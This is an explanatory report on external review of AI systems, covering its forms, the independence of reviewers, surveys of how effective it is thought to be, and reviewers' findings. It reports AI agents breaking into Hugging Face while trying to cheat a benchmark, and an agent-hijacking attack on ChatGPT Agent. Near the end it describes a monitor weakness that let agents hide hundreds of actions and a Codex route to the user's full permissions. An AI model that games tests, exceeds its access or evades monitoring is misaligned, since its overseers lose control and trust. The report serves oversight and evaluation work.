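# External independent review of AI systems: what surveys say of its effectiveness, and what makes a review credible

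## What external review is and who carries it out

External review of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the practices around it, by people who do not work for the company that builds or runs it. For example, a bank might pay a security firm to attack its new chatbot, or an AI company might let a nonprofit test a model before release. These outsiders may be called evaluators, assessors, auditors or red teams, but this report calls them all reviewers.

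*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's own staff cannot foresee every way their system might fail, especially once a close-knit team has stopped voicing doubts. The company also wants to release on time, which puts pressure on its safety team to narrow a test or sign off early. Readers have better reason to believe outside reviewers, but outsiders usually see too little of the system to judge its risks well. Most disputes about external review are fundamentally about this trade-off between credibility and knowledge.

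### Deployers and frontier developers

Most organisations that use AI are deployers, meaning they use it in their own products or offices, usually on top of a model that another company built. An insurer with a customer assistant, for example, writes the assistant's instructions, chooses which documents it can read, and decides whether it can issue refunds or only discuss them. A reviewer can inspect all of that. The underlying model usually sits on the supplier's servers, and the reviewer has only black-box access to it, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see what happens in between.

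A frontier developer builds models at or near the highest level of capability, which Brundage and colleagues define as within one year of the best available performance. Review of such a company covers not only its products but also its unreleased models, its training process, its protection against theft of the models, and how its managers decide that a model is safe enough to release. It also has to cover AI that the company uses only internally, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing them. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

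The insurer's review depends on the developer's. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. The insurer's review can show that its assistant behaved well on the inputs tested, with that week's version of the model, but it reveals little about the model itself, which the supplier may change next month. *Frontier AI Auditing* deliberately excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, so a deployer can use its terms but will not find a ready-made procedure in it.

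### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm that the system does, while security concerns harm that attackers do to the system or through it. If the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage, that is a fairly typical safety failure. It is a security failure if a stranger persuades the assistant to hand over her file.

Brundage and colleagues divide the risks more finely, into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Misuse and information security are security risks, and the other two are safety risks. Not all companies use the terms this way. OpenAI, for instance, counts testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon as safety work, though the harm would come through an attacker. It therefore helps if anyone ordering "a safety review" names the harms they have in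 mind.

An AI agent's model and the software around it are hard to test separately. In July 2025 a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an agent's behaviour through material it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Finding this attack probably required testing both the software and the model, because the flaws looked harmless on their own and a test of the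 model alone would probably have missed them.

### The forms of review and what each delivers

People use the names of these forms loosely. A buyer learns more by asking what the reviewer will hand over at the end.

In red-teaming, the reviewer attacks the system or tries to make it misbehave. The developer or deployer usually orders it shortly before a launch, and the red team uses the same channels an attacker would, such as prompts, uploaded files and web pages that the system reads. The company receives the successful attacks, with transcripts, and its engineers use them to repair the safeguards. If the red team finds none, the system may still have weaknesses that another team, or the same team with more time, would find.

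A penetration test comes from ordinary computer security and targets the software around the model, such as servers, logins, databases, and the connections an assistant uses to reach customer records. The owner hires a firm and agrees on targets and dates in writing, since breaking into a computer without permission is generally a crime. The firm delivers a list of weaknesses ranked by severity, with the steps to reproduce each one. Even a thorough test may not examine what the assistant tells customers.

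In a bug bounty, the company publishes rules and a reward scale, and anyone who finds a qualifying flaw can claim the money. Participants mostly have access only to what the public can use. The company receives individual reports, sometimes very good ones, but no account of which parts of the system nobody examined.

A model evaluation is a structured test that produces a score or a judgement about one thing a model can do or tends to do. A developer or a government institute may order one, but anyone can test a public model without being asked. Reviewers who work with the developer get more access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations received early versions of GPT-5. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested it both with and without its safety measures to assess its underlying capabilities. Several others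 could read its chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

OpenAI also uses two kinds of review related to model evaluation. In expert probing, specialists in a field try their own scenarios on a model and score the help it gives. For GPT-5, a panel used a version that answers any request, however harmful, and judged how much it would help a novice in biology compared with an expert like themselves. In methodology review, outsiders check the developer's experiment instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download, because the experiment involved retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few organisations outside the big AI companies had the resources to repeat it. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it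 adopted and why it rejected the others.

An audit checks a company's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a combination of verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (such as how much computing power the company used in training), and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. The company normally commissions the audit, though Illinois law will require large frontier developers to do so from 2028. The auditor examines records and internal systems, interviews staff, and writes a report for people who will never see that material. The report deserves less confidence the more the auditor accepted without checking, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from level one, where the auditor relies heavily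 on what the company provides, to level four, where the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible, so much of what people now call an AI audit provides only limited assurance. Their paper advocates for such audits as well as analysing them, and Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that launched in January 2026 and promotes them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

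In an embedded review, outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. So far they have always done so at the company's invitation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the model internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. A tester who had two weeks with a finished product could hardly address the question about training. The review produces a public report, often with gaps. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, the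 developer of the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

### From GPT-4 to embedded reviewers

Outside testing of frontier models took shape around GPT-4. The first evaluation report listed on the website of METR, a nonprofit, is dated 17 March 2023 and covers GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI says it has used outside testers since the GPT-4 launch. In 2023 the White House also backed a public test of models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The data firm Scale AI provided the platform and described the plan in *Building Trust in AI*. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies voluntarily committed to internal and external red-teaming for severe threats. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with CAISI for more than a year.

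The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents changed external review in autumn 2026. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. By then both companies had also signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators.

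### The main reviewers

- METR, a nonprofit, tests how far models can work on their own and reviews developers' published assessments of their own risks. It has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week check of how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).
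- SecureBio, a nonprofit, measures whether models could help someone make biological weapons, partly through its Virology Capabilities Test.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release and probes their safeguards, under voluntary agreements with the developers.
- CAISI, its US counterpart, concentrates on cyber, chemical, biological and other national security risks.
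- Commercial firms do much the same work for a fee. Irregular specialises in cyber and was Anthropic's partner in such evaluations, as IT Brief New Zealand reported. Faculty belongs to Accenture, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model while it trains. Scale AI has offered testing to both builders and buyers of AI.

A deployer will in practice hire from the commercial group, since the nonprofits and government institutes spend their time on frontier models.

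### Why external does not mean independent

A company's own testers examine a system first and see the most of it, but they answer to the managers who want to launch it. None of the reviewers listed above answer to those managers, though other ties can compromise their independence.

Accenture is the clearest case of an external reviewer with a business interest in the company it reviews. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 of the firm's staff. Nine months later Accenture became Anthropic's embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work and Anthropic paying for it. The review is external because Accenture's staff do not work for Anthropic, but Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) pointed out that the two companies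 did not address this conflict in their press releases. Anthropic has since written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that standard because of its size. It looks much harder for the firm to meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, reported by Tom's Guide, which would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the company under review.

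Refusing payment makes a reviewer more independent, but not fully so. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased models and free use of released ones. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Independence also depends on who controls the work. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as experts pointed out in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the embedded teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Government institutes have no fees or sales to protect, but companies can decline their reviews while the agreements remain voluntary, and a government may have its own reasons to prefer one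 result.

Some reviews are done without the company's cooperation. METR lists fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model files anyone can download. The companies could not delay or cut these reports, but METR did not see how the companies trained the models or what they were running in-house.

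## What surveys say about its effectiveness

HackerOne's *Nearly Half of Security Professionals Agree GenAI Is One of Their Biggest* (2024), a press release published in September, reports that 68% of 500 security professionals surveyed in the US and Europe considered an external and unbiased review of AI implementations the most effective way to identify AI safety and security issues. Of the available figures, this one most directly supports external review of AI, but HackerOne sells such reviews. It connects businesses with freelance security researchers, who look for flaws in their systems through bug bounties, penetration tests and AI red-teaming. HackerOne hired the polling firm Opinion Matters to conduct the survey between 31 July and 6 August 2024.

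The phrase "AI implementations" suggests tools that an organisation already uses, such as a customer assistant, so the answer mostly concerns deployers. In the next sentence of the release, HackerOne gave AI red-teaming by its own network as an example of this kind of review. The release also reported that HackerOne's AI red-teaming business was growing 200% quarter over quarter.

### From "identify" to "mitigate"

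The claim changed within two months, and HackerOne was the first to change it. On 7 November the company announced its annual study, the *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), in a press release that said the 68% now considered external review the most effective way to "mitigate AI safety and security risks overall". The release's subtitle gives the figure as 67%, refers to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and uses the verb "uncover".

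News outlets then mixed the versions. Help Net Security's *How human ingenuity continues to outpace automated security tools* (2024) paired the 67% figure with the word "mitigate". BetaNews' *Businesses turn to humans to combat AI threats* printed both percentages a paragraph apart, as though they were separate findings. SecurityBrief UK changed "most effective" to "vital", a weaker claim, since many things can be vital at once.

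The missing percentage point may come from rounding, or from HackerOne combining two groups of respondents. The full report attributes the 67% to "security leaders and HackerOne customers", and HackerOne had asked a group of its customers the same questions about AI. Its annual customer survey had 50 respondents. If HackerOne pooled them with the 500, between half and two-thirds of the customers must have agreed, which would make them slightly less keen on external review than the other respondents.

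The change of verb, from finding flaws to mitigating risk, matters more. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a stranger can talk an insurer's assistant into handing over a customer's file. The discovery reduces the risk to customers only if the engineers accept it and repair the flaw, and if the repair also stops a slightly different version of the attack. The insurer could also reduce the risk without finding anything, by taking away the assistant's access to customer files. A security professional could therefore reasonably believe that outsiders are best at finding flaws and that restricting access is best at reducing risk. The September release and the full report both describe finding, so the respondents probably answered a question about finding, and anyone who quotes the figure with "mitigate" overstates what they said.

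### How much the 68% can bear

Statistical error is the smallest problem with the figure. If Opinion Matters had drawn its 500 people at random from all security professionals in the countries it covered, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.041

or about 4 points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 64% and 72%, still a clear majority. But this formula accounts only for luck in the draw. It leaves out errors that come from whom the pollster could reach and how HackerOne worded the question, and polling ten times as many people in the same way would not shrink those at all.

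HackerOne's own report suggests that errors from the choice of whom to ask can be much larger than 4 points. Of the 500 professionals, 62% were confident that they could secure their organisation's use of generative AI, against 38% of the customers, and 70% thought legislation would make AI safer, against 39% of the customers. If the customer group was the 50 people in the annual survey, its answers have a margin of error of about 14 points, but the gaps of 24 and 31 points are well beyond that.

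HackerOne described the 500 respondents as "security professionals across the US and Europe" in September and as "global security leaders" in November. Neither press release breaks them down by job, country or company size, or explains how Opinion Matters recruited them. A breakdown by job would help because a junior analyst and a head of security may have quite different views on bringing in outsiders.

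The wording is a more serious problem. HackerOne's phrase is "external and unbiased review", and hardly anyone would prefer a biased review. Some of the respondents' enthusiasm was probably for the absence of bias rather than for the use of outsiders. Actual outside reviewers may not be unbiased, since they may hope for repeat business or have other ties to the client, as Accenture has to Anthropic. HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019* (2019), published five years before the survey, already told readers that "an external unbiased eye is best", so it seems likely that the question grew out of the company's sales language.

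The strength of the 68% result also depends on what respondents could compare external review with when they rated it "most effective", and on how they could answer. The result is striking if they had to choose one answer from a list that included internal testing, staff training and automated tools, and less so if they could tick several. It is fairly weak if they only had to agree or disagree with the sentence, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements put to them one at a time.

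HackerOne's treatment of another figure is a reason for caution. Its September press release said 48% of respondents believed AI was "the most significant security risk" to their organisation. In the full report, the same 48% called generative AI one of the most significant risks, in response to a question about which "risks are of most concern". HackerOne apparently based the press release's ranking on a question that allowed several answers, and it may have done the same with external review.

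HackerOne does not appear to have published the questionnaire. Neither press release includes the question or the answer options, and nor does the report page that gives the 67% figure. Anyone basing a decision on the figure could ask the company for both, and for how it recruited respondents. Until then, it would be fair to write in a board paper that about two-thirds of 500 security professionals favoured external reviews as a way to find flaws in AI systems, in a survey paid for by a company that sells such reviews.

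Fewer organisations had acted on this opinion. In HackerOne's *Survey* (2024), conducted by the pollster Censuswide in April 2024, 37% of 300 IT and security professionals in the US said their organisation had AI red-teaming in place. That figure may include red-teaming by the organisation's own staff, so the share using outsiders was probably lower.

### Later surveys of security practitioners

More recently, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, wrote in *AI Security vs. AI Safety* that 65% of security leaders call external testing "important or critical" for protecting AI systems, and that only a third feel they have the in-house resources to manage AI risks. The finding about external testing is a milder claim than the one from 2024, because respondents who think it important may think other measures more important.

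The 65% figure is also hard to trace. Sprague's footnotes describe three surveys from 2025, but she does not say which one the figure comes from. One covered 1,825 freelance researchers on HackerOne's platform, who are not security leaders, so the figure presumably comes from one of the other two. In the spring, one of these surveyed 400 chief information security officers (CISOs, the executives in charge of a company's security). In the summer, the other surveyed 99 representatives of HackerOne customers. The figure does not appear in HackerOne's *The 15% Advantage* (2025), the published account of the CISO survey. If it comes from the customer survey, the margin of error is about 9 points even if we generously assume random sampling, and all the respondents represented existing customers of HackerOne, which ran the survey.

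The consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed chief information security officers (CISOs) for HackerOne in April and May 2025, in the US, the UK, Australia and Singapore. The survey covered "crowdsourced security", HackerOne's term for bug bounties, penetration tests by outside firms, and published channels through which anyone can report a flaw. Of the CISOs who used some form of it, 73% called it effective at finding and eliminating security flaws in general, and more than 80% called it effective against AI flaws.

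That second result is odd, because only one in three CISOs included AI systems in this sort of testing, while more than three-quarters used crowdsourced security in some form. Unless Oxford Economics asked the AI question only of those who had tested AI, many respondents rated something they had not tried.

HackerOne also concludes from the survey that the more CISOs invest, "the more convinced they are", as though the investment produced the conviction. Its evidence is that CISOs who used all three methods, and applied them to both AI and data privacy, were twice as likely as partial users to call crowdsourced testing very effective. But CISOs who already believe in outside testing will buy more of it, and those who were disappointed will have stopped, so the heaviest users would be the most satisfied even if the testing did nothing. At one point HackerOne calls the shares of CISOs who find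 the method effective "detection rates", but a detection rate is the proportion of existing flaws that a test catches, which a poll of executives can't measure.

In March 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a survey of more than 300 security leaders in six countries, all at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. Among organisations that HackerOne considers under-tested, 89% reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, compared with 84% of the whole sample, so under-tested organisations were only a little worse off than average. The 89% is the survey's headline number and is easy to misread as the share of organisations that lack proper testing.

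By a rough calculation, chance could account for the difference between the under-tested group and the rest. Of the respondents, 66% formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. If the under-tested group is the remaining 34%, the rate for the better-tested majority must be (0.84 − 0.34 × 0.89) ÷ 0.66, or about 81%, which is about 8 points below the under-tested group's 89%. With roughly 100 organisations in one group and 200 in the other, the margin of error on that difference is also about 8 points.

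HackerOne also compares organisations that test at least 91% of their AI systems with all the others. The first group was 16% less likely to report an incident, which the company takes as proof that coverage reduces the likelihood of one. That may be true, but having more systems could explain both lower coverage and more incidents. An organisation with two AI systems can test them all much more easily than one with ten, and HackerOne's respondents with eight to ten systems also reported 82% more types of attack than those with two.

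The survey also counts attacks and vulnerabilities together, which biases the result in the other direction. A careful organisation may report more vulnerabilities simply because its testing found them. The questions also covered testing by anyone, including a company's own staff. The survey is therefore weak evidence for testing AI systems widely, and hardly any evidence for having outsiders do it.

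The other large practitioner survey of 2026, SANS Institute (2026), polled 536 practitioners and 57 senior security leaders. The institute trains security staff, and the survey's fourteen sponsors include Google, Microsoft and several security vendors. Its announcement of the results mentions no question about outside review. It does report that 61% of practitioners use AI in red-team work, up from 33% a year earlier. That figure covers the use of AI as a tool for attacking other systems. It doesn't measure how many practitioners have had an AI system attacked on purpose, though it could easily be cited in an argument for outside review.

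SANS also found that 76% of practitioners now help govern their organisation's use of AI, but more than half said they had no formal audit framework to support them. Many of these organisations would therefore have to decide on audit criteria before an auditor could begin.

SANS also asked which control works best against AI-driven threats. Nearly half named behavioural detection (software that flags unusual activity), 45% named user training and 39% named review by human analysts. The shares total well over 100%, so respondents could evidently name several "most effective" controls. A figure like HackerOne's 68% can arise in the same way, without most people having ranked external review first.

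### What AI specialists think

Surveys of AI risk specialists asked questions that are better documented, and most of the respondents did not sell such reviews. They were thinking of frontier developers, so their answers apply only indirectly to an insurer with a customer assistant.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to complete a survey, and 51 took part between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey concerned companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Participants rated 50 statements about what these companies should do on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. All but one of them (98%) agreed that the companies should have third parties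 audit their models, and the same share agreed that the companies should carry out red-teaming.

The 98% agreement is less informative than it looks, because the experts agreed with almost everything. The average statement won 85% agreement, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement, so 85% is a better baseline for comparison than 50%. The median participant finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating. Schuett and colleagues suspect that more exact statements would have drawn less agreement than these abstract ones. Experts could agree that a company should have an outside audit without considering who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see or who reads the result.

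Agreement in the survey seems to depend on who the outsider is. Having rival companies examine each other's work was among the least popular ideas, with 15% disagreeing and another 18% unsure, although a rival is external and may be better qualified than most outsiders. The questions were also about what companies ought to do, so an expert might want audits for accountability while doubting that they prevent much harm.

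Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking whether audits work. They surveyed 76 experts, chosen for influential publications, leadership roles in professional bodies and participation in major AI conferences. About 41% worked in universities, 40% in nonprofits and 8% (six people) in industry. The experts considered 27 measures that a developer of general-purpose AI could take, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, filtering a model's outputs and running bug bounties. For each, they stated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and harmful bias and discrimination.

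Third-party audits of models before release did well in all four areas. The table compares them with bug bounties, using totals summed from the paper's charts.

| Risk area | Strongly agree that audits work | Agree strongly or somewhat | Rank of audits among 27 measures | Agree that bug bounties work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sectors | 34% | 79% | joint 3rd | 57% |
| Democratic processes | 29% | 62% | joint 7th | 41% |
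| CBRN | 43% | 87% | 2nd | 64% |
| Bias and discrimination | 46% | 79% | 2nd | 58% |

There was no area in which a majority of the experts strongly agreed. They were most positive about CBRN risks, where an auditor can test before release whether a model gives dangerous help. They were least positive about democratic processes, perhaps because harm there depends more on what people do with a model after release.

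In this survey, specialists favoured some forms of external review much more than others. Audits scored around 20 points higher than bug bounties in every area. Bug bounties ranked in the lower half of the list in every area, and 24th of 27 for democratic processes. Because they are a large part of what HackerOne sells, it is hard to treat HackerOne's survey and this one as support for the same thing. The specialists also gave high ratings, from 63% to 83%, to outside assessment of a developer's own testing procedure, which resembles the methodology review that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

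The experts' ratings of audits also rest on generous assumptions. Uuk and colleagues defined an audit as an independent assessment by auditors with "appropriate access", and asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Brundage and colleagues place today's best audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, so the experts were rating something better than a developer can currently buy. The word "unbiased" in HackerOne's question creates a similar problem.

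The method also favoured the measures. In drawing up the list, Uuk and colleagues looked for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks or that had some record of success elsewhere. The results included all 76 respondents in all four risk areas, so a specialist in discrimination could also rate measures for nuclear risk, though anyone could answer "I don't know". Three of the paper's six authors, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the paper recommends that regulators make independent oversight compulsory. They therefore had an interest in the answer, though a different one from a vendor's. To their credit, Uuk and colleagues describe their results as perceived effectiveness and call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

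### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a survey in 2026 with support from the same Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 350 invitations were sent through professional networks and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents could claim $150 for their time.

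The survey's published results include a closed question about testing, but none about independent testing. Respondents rated several approaches to preventing AI catastrophes on a scale from one (not effective) to five (highly effective). 74% gave "model testing and evaluation" a four or a five, the highest share for any approach. Elsewhere the report gives this figure as 79%, without explaining the difference. The description does not specify who does the testing, so someone who trusts developers to test their own models could have given it a five. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured the earlier ones.

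When asked to describe in their own words the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, a number of respondents wrote that the government cannot test AI systems for itself and has to accept vendors' claims. One described "no independent capacity for evaluation". These answers have some value because nobody had suggested the idea to the respondents or called it "unbiased". But the report does not count how many people raised the point, and they were complaining that the government lacks the capacity rather than reporting that they had seen independent testing succeed.

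### Comparing the groups

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 51 AI experts, April–May 2023 | Whether companies building AGI should have third-party model audits | 98% agree | Its seven authors |
| HackerOne, 2024 | 500 security professionals, US and Europe, July–August 2024 | Most effective way to identify AI safety and security issues | 68% for external, unbiased review | HackerOne, through Opinion Matters |
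| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts on AI and its risks, published November 2024 | Whether third-party audits before release would reduce four risks | 62% to 87% agree | Researchers at the Future of Life Institute and elsewhere |
| HackerOne, 2025 | 400 CISOs in four countries, April–May 2025 | Whether crowdsourced testing works against AI flaws (users only) | Over 80% call it effective | HackerOne, through Oxford Economics |
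| Sprague | Probably 99 HackerOne customers or 400 CISOs, 2025 | Importance of external testing for AI | 65% "important or critical" | HackerOne |
| HackerOne, 2026 | Over 300 security leaders in six countries, January–February 2026 | Their own AI testing and incidents | 89% of under-tested organisations report an attack or flaw, 84% of all | HackerOne |
| SANS Institute | 536 practitioners and 57 leaders, 2026 | Use and governance of AI | No reported question on outside review | SANS, with fourteen sponsors |
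| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security professionals, April–July 2026 | Effectiveness of model testing, by anyone, against catastrophe | 74% rate it four or five out of five | Institute for Security and Technology, with the Future of Life Institute |

These eight results cannot be averaged, because hardly any two groups answered the same question. They are also not all independent, since HackerOne paid for at least three of the surveys and the Future of Life Institute was involved in two more. The specialist surveys also drew on people who already worked on AI risk, who are more likely than most to want external review.

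Still, the groups that did judge outside checks all leaned in favor of them, even though their interests differ. Some of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed worked at the companies that auditors would examine, and this group agreed with the 50 proposed practices more strongly than the academics did. This is reasonable evidence that external review is a normal thing to ask for, including from a supplier. A manager who proposes one will find support among security staff as well as AI specialists, and 98% of the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought audits before release were technically feasible.

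The surveys are much less useful to a buyer with a limited budget. The insurer might be able to afford either an outside red team for a month or another security engineer for half a year, but no published result compares the two or estimates how many incidents a review prevents. The nearest thing to practical advice is the preference for audits over bug bounties, which comes from people who were thinking about frontier models.

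### Measuring effectiveness instead of opinion

Perceived effectiveness is the share of people who believe a measure works. Measured effectiveness is the difference in results between systems that had the measure and otherwise similar systems that did not. The two can easily differ. In HackerOne's April 2024 poll, 95% of respondents were confident they could defend against AI-driven threats, but a third said their organisation had suffered an AI-related security incident in the past year.

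Measuring how well reviewers find flaws would require a different study from measuring whether their reviews reduce risk. For the first, engineers could plant a known set of flaws, perhaps forty of varying severity, in copies of a working system. Internal and external teams would get the same hours and access, and neither would know how many flaws had been planted. The researchers would then compare the share each team found, giving more weight to severe flaws, and also count false alarms. Repeating this across a range of systems, with teams assigned randomly, would show whether external teams find more flaws or only different ones.

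This design is limited because engineers can plant only the flaws they can imagine, and outsiders are hired partly to find the others. The study should therefore also count genuine flaws that nobody planted, using judges who do not know which team reported them.

Even without planted flaws, comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team caught 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it catches flaws in general at that rate, its 15 finds are 30% of the total, which puts the total at 50. The teams found 29 between them, so about 21 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate tends to be too low when some flaws are easy for everyone to find, because those flaws inflate the overlap, but it is still better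 than assuming a system is sound because reviewers reported no flaws.

Reduced risk is harder to measure, because it requires waiting to see what goes wrong. A large company or a group of insurers could list the AI systems they plan to launch and randomly choose which ones get an external review first. The rest would get internal testing at the same cost, so that the study would measure the value of external review rather than of testing in general. Both groups would then run for a year under identical monitoring. The researchers would count actual harm, such as leaked files or wrongly paid claims, rather than known vulnerabilities, because reviewed systems will have more known flaws just because someone looked. The same problem complicates HackerOne's 2026 survey. A company unwilling to leave any system permanently without external review could randomize the order of reviews and use the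 systems still waiting as the comparison group.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 10% of systems normally have a serious incident in a year and external review cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few deployers have that many, though an insurer of AI risks or a large cloud provider might. Experiments on checking are possible, and researchers have run one on auditors in India.

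Nobody could do this with frontier developers, because there are only a handful. A more realistic study of them would follow individual reviews closely. Before each release, the reviewer and the developer's own safety team would separately write down which failures they expected and how likely each was, and give their forecasts to a third party. A year later, researchers would compare both sets of forecasts with what had happened and with the changes the company made because of the review. The result would be uncertain with so few cases, but the study would show whether outsiders had foreseen anything that insiders had not.

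A survey could also improve on those in the table by asking security leaders for facts, such as how many serious flaws their last external review found, how many of those their staff already knew about, and how many they had fixed six months later. A deployer can record the same three numbers for its own reviews with little effort.

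## What outside reviewers have found

Reviewers' own reports give a better idea of what external review delivers than surveys, which record what people expect of it. People who argue for review usually say that insiders share blind spots and have a stake in the answer, and that outsiders bring other methods and have less to lose from bad news. They conclude that the two groups together should miss less than insiders alone.

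### How much a second team adds

If a system has 100 flaws and the company's own testers catch 70, 30 remain. An outside reviewer who catches half of those leaves 15 undetected, while one who catches a fifth leaves 24.

The first outsider may be no better at testing than the second. Each might find 60 of the 100 flaws working alone, and they might differ only in how many of those 60 the insiders had already found. The table adds a third outsider, who is a much weaker tester overall but searches where the insiders never looked.

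| Outsider | Flaws found | Already known to insiders | New | Left in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks like the insiders | 60 | 54 | 6 | 24 |
| Works differently | 60 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Weaker, but very different | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The weakest tester reports the fewest flaws but is the most useful, so a client who judges reviewers by how many flaws they report could easily hire the wrong one. Former employees of the company, and firms that run the same automated tools as its staff, will probably resemble the tester in the top row. Such a reviewer may add little that extra internal work wouldn't. If another month of internal testing found 5 more flaws, 25 would remain, only one more than after this outsider's review.

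The numbers are only an illustration, in which every flaw is equally serious and counts as caught once somebody has seen it. This leaves out the insiders' stake in the answer. If the insiders see 70 flaws but persuade themselves that 10 are harmless, an outsider could help a great deal just by disagreeing about those 10.

### Weaknesses in software

OpenAI monitors its AI agents so that staff can catch them doing something they shouldn't. In the summer of 2026 it let two outside researchers examine the monitoring system, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August, according to the news outlet CNA. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but only with an escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

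The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. The researchers also identified a potential way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get around security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. An agent that should edit only one project could then, for example, delete any file that its user can delete. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the findings, but the public received only a broad summary.

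This is probably the best evidence for the argument about blind spots. In three weeks, two people found a way past a safeguard that OpenAI's engineers had built and had presumably studied for much longer. It is less clear how much the pair added, because OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the pilot. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on 21 July and before, so OpenAI's engineers might have found some of the weaknesses themselves a month later. Placing the two researchers in the table above would also require knowing how many weaknesses OpenAI's staff had already listed, and how many of those the researchers found again.

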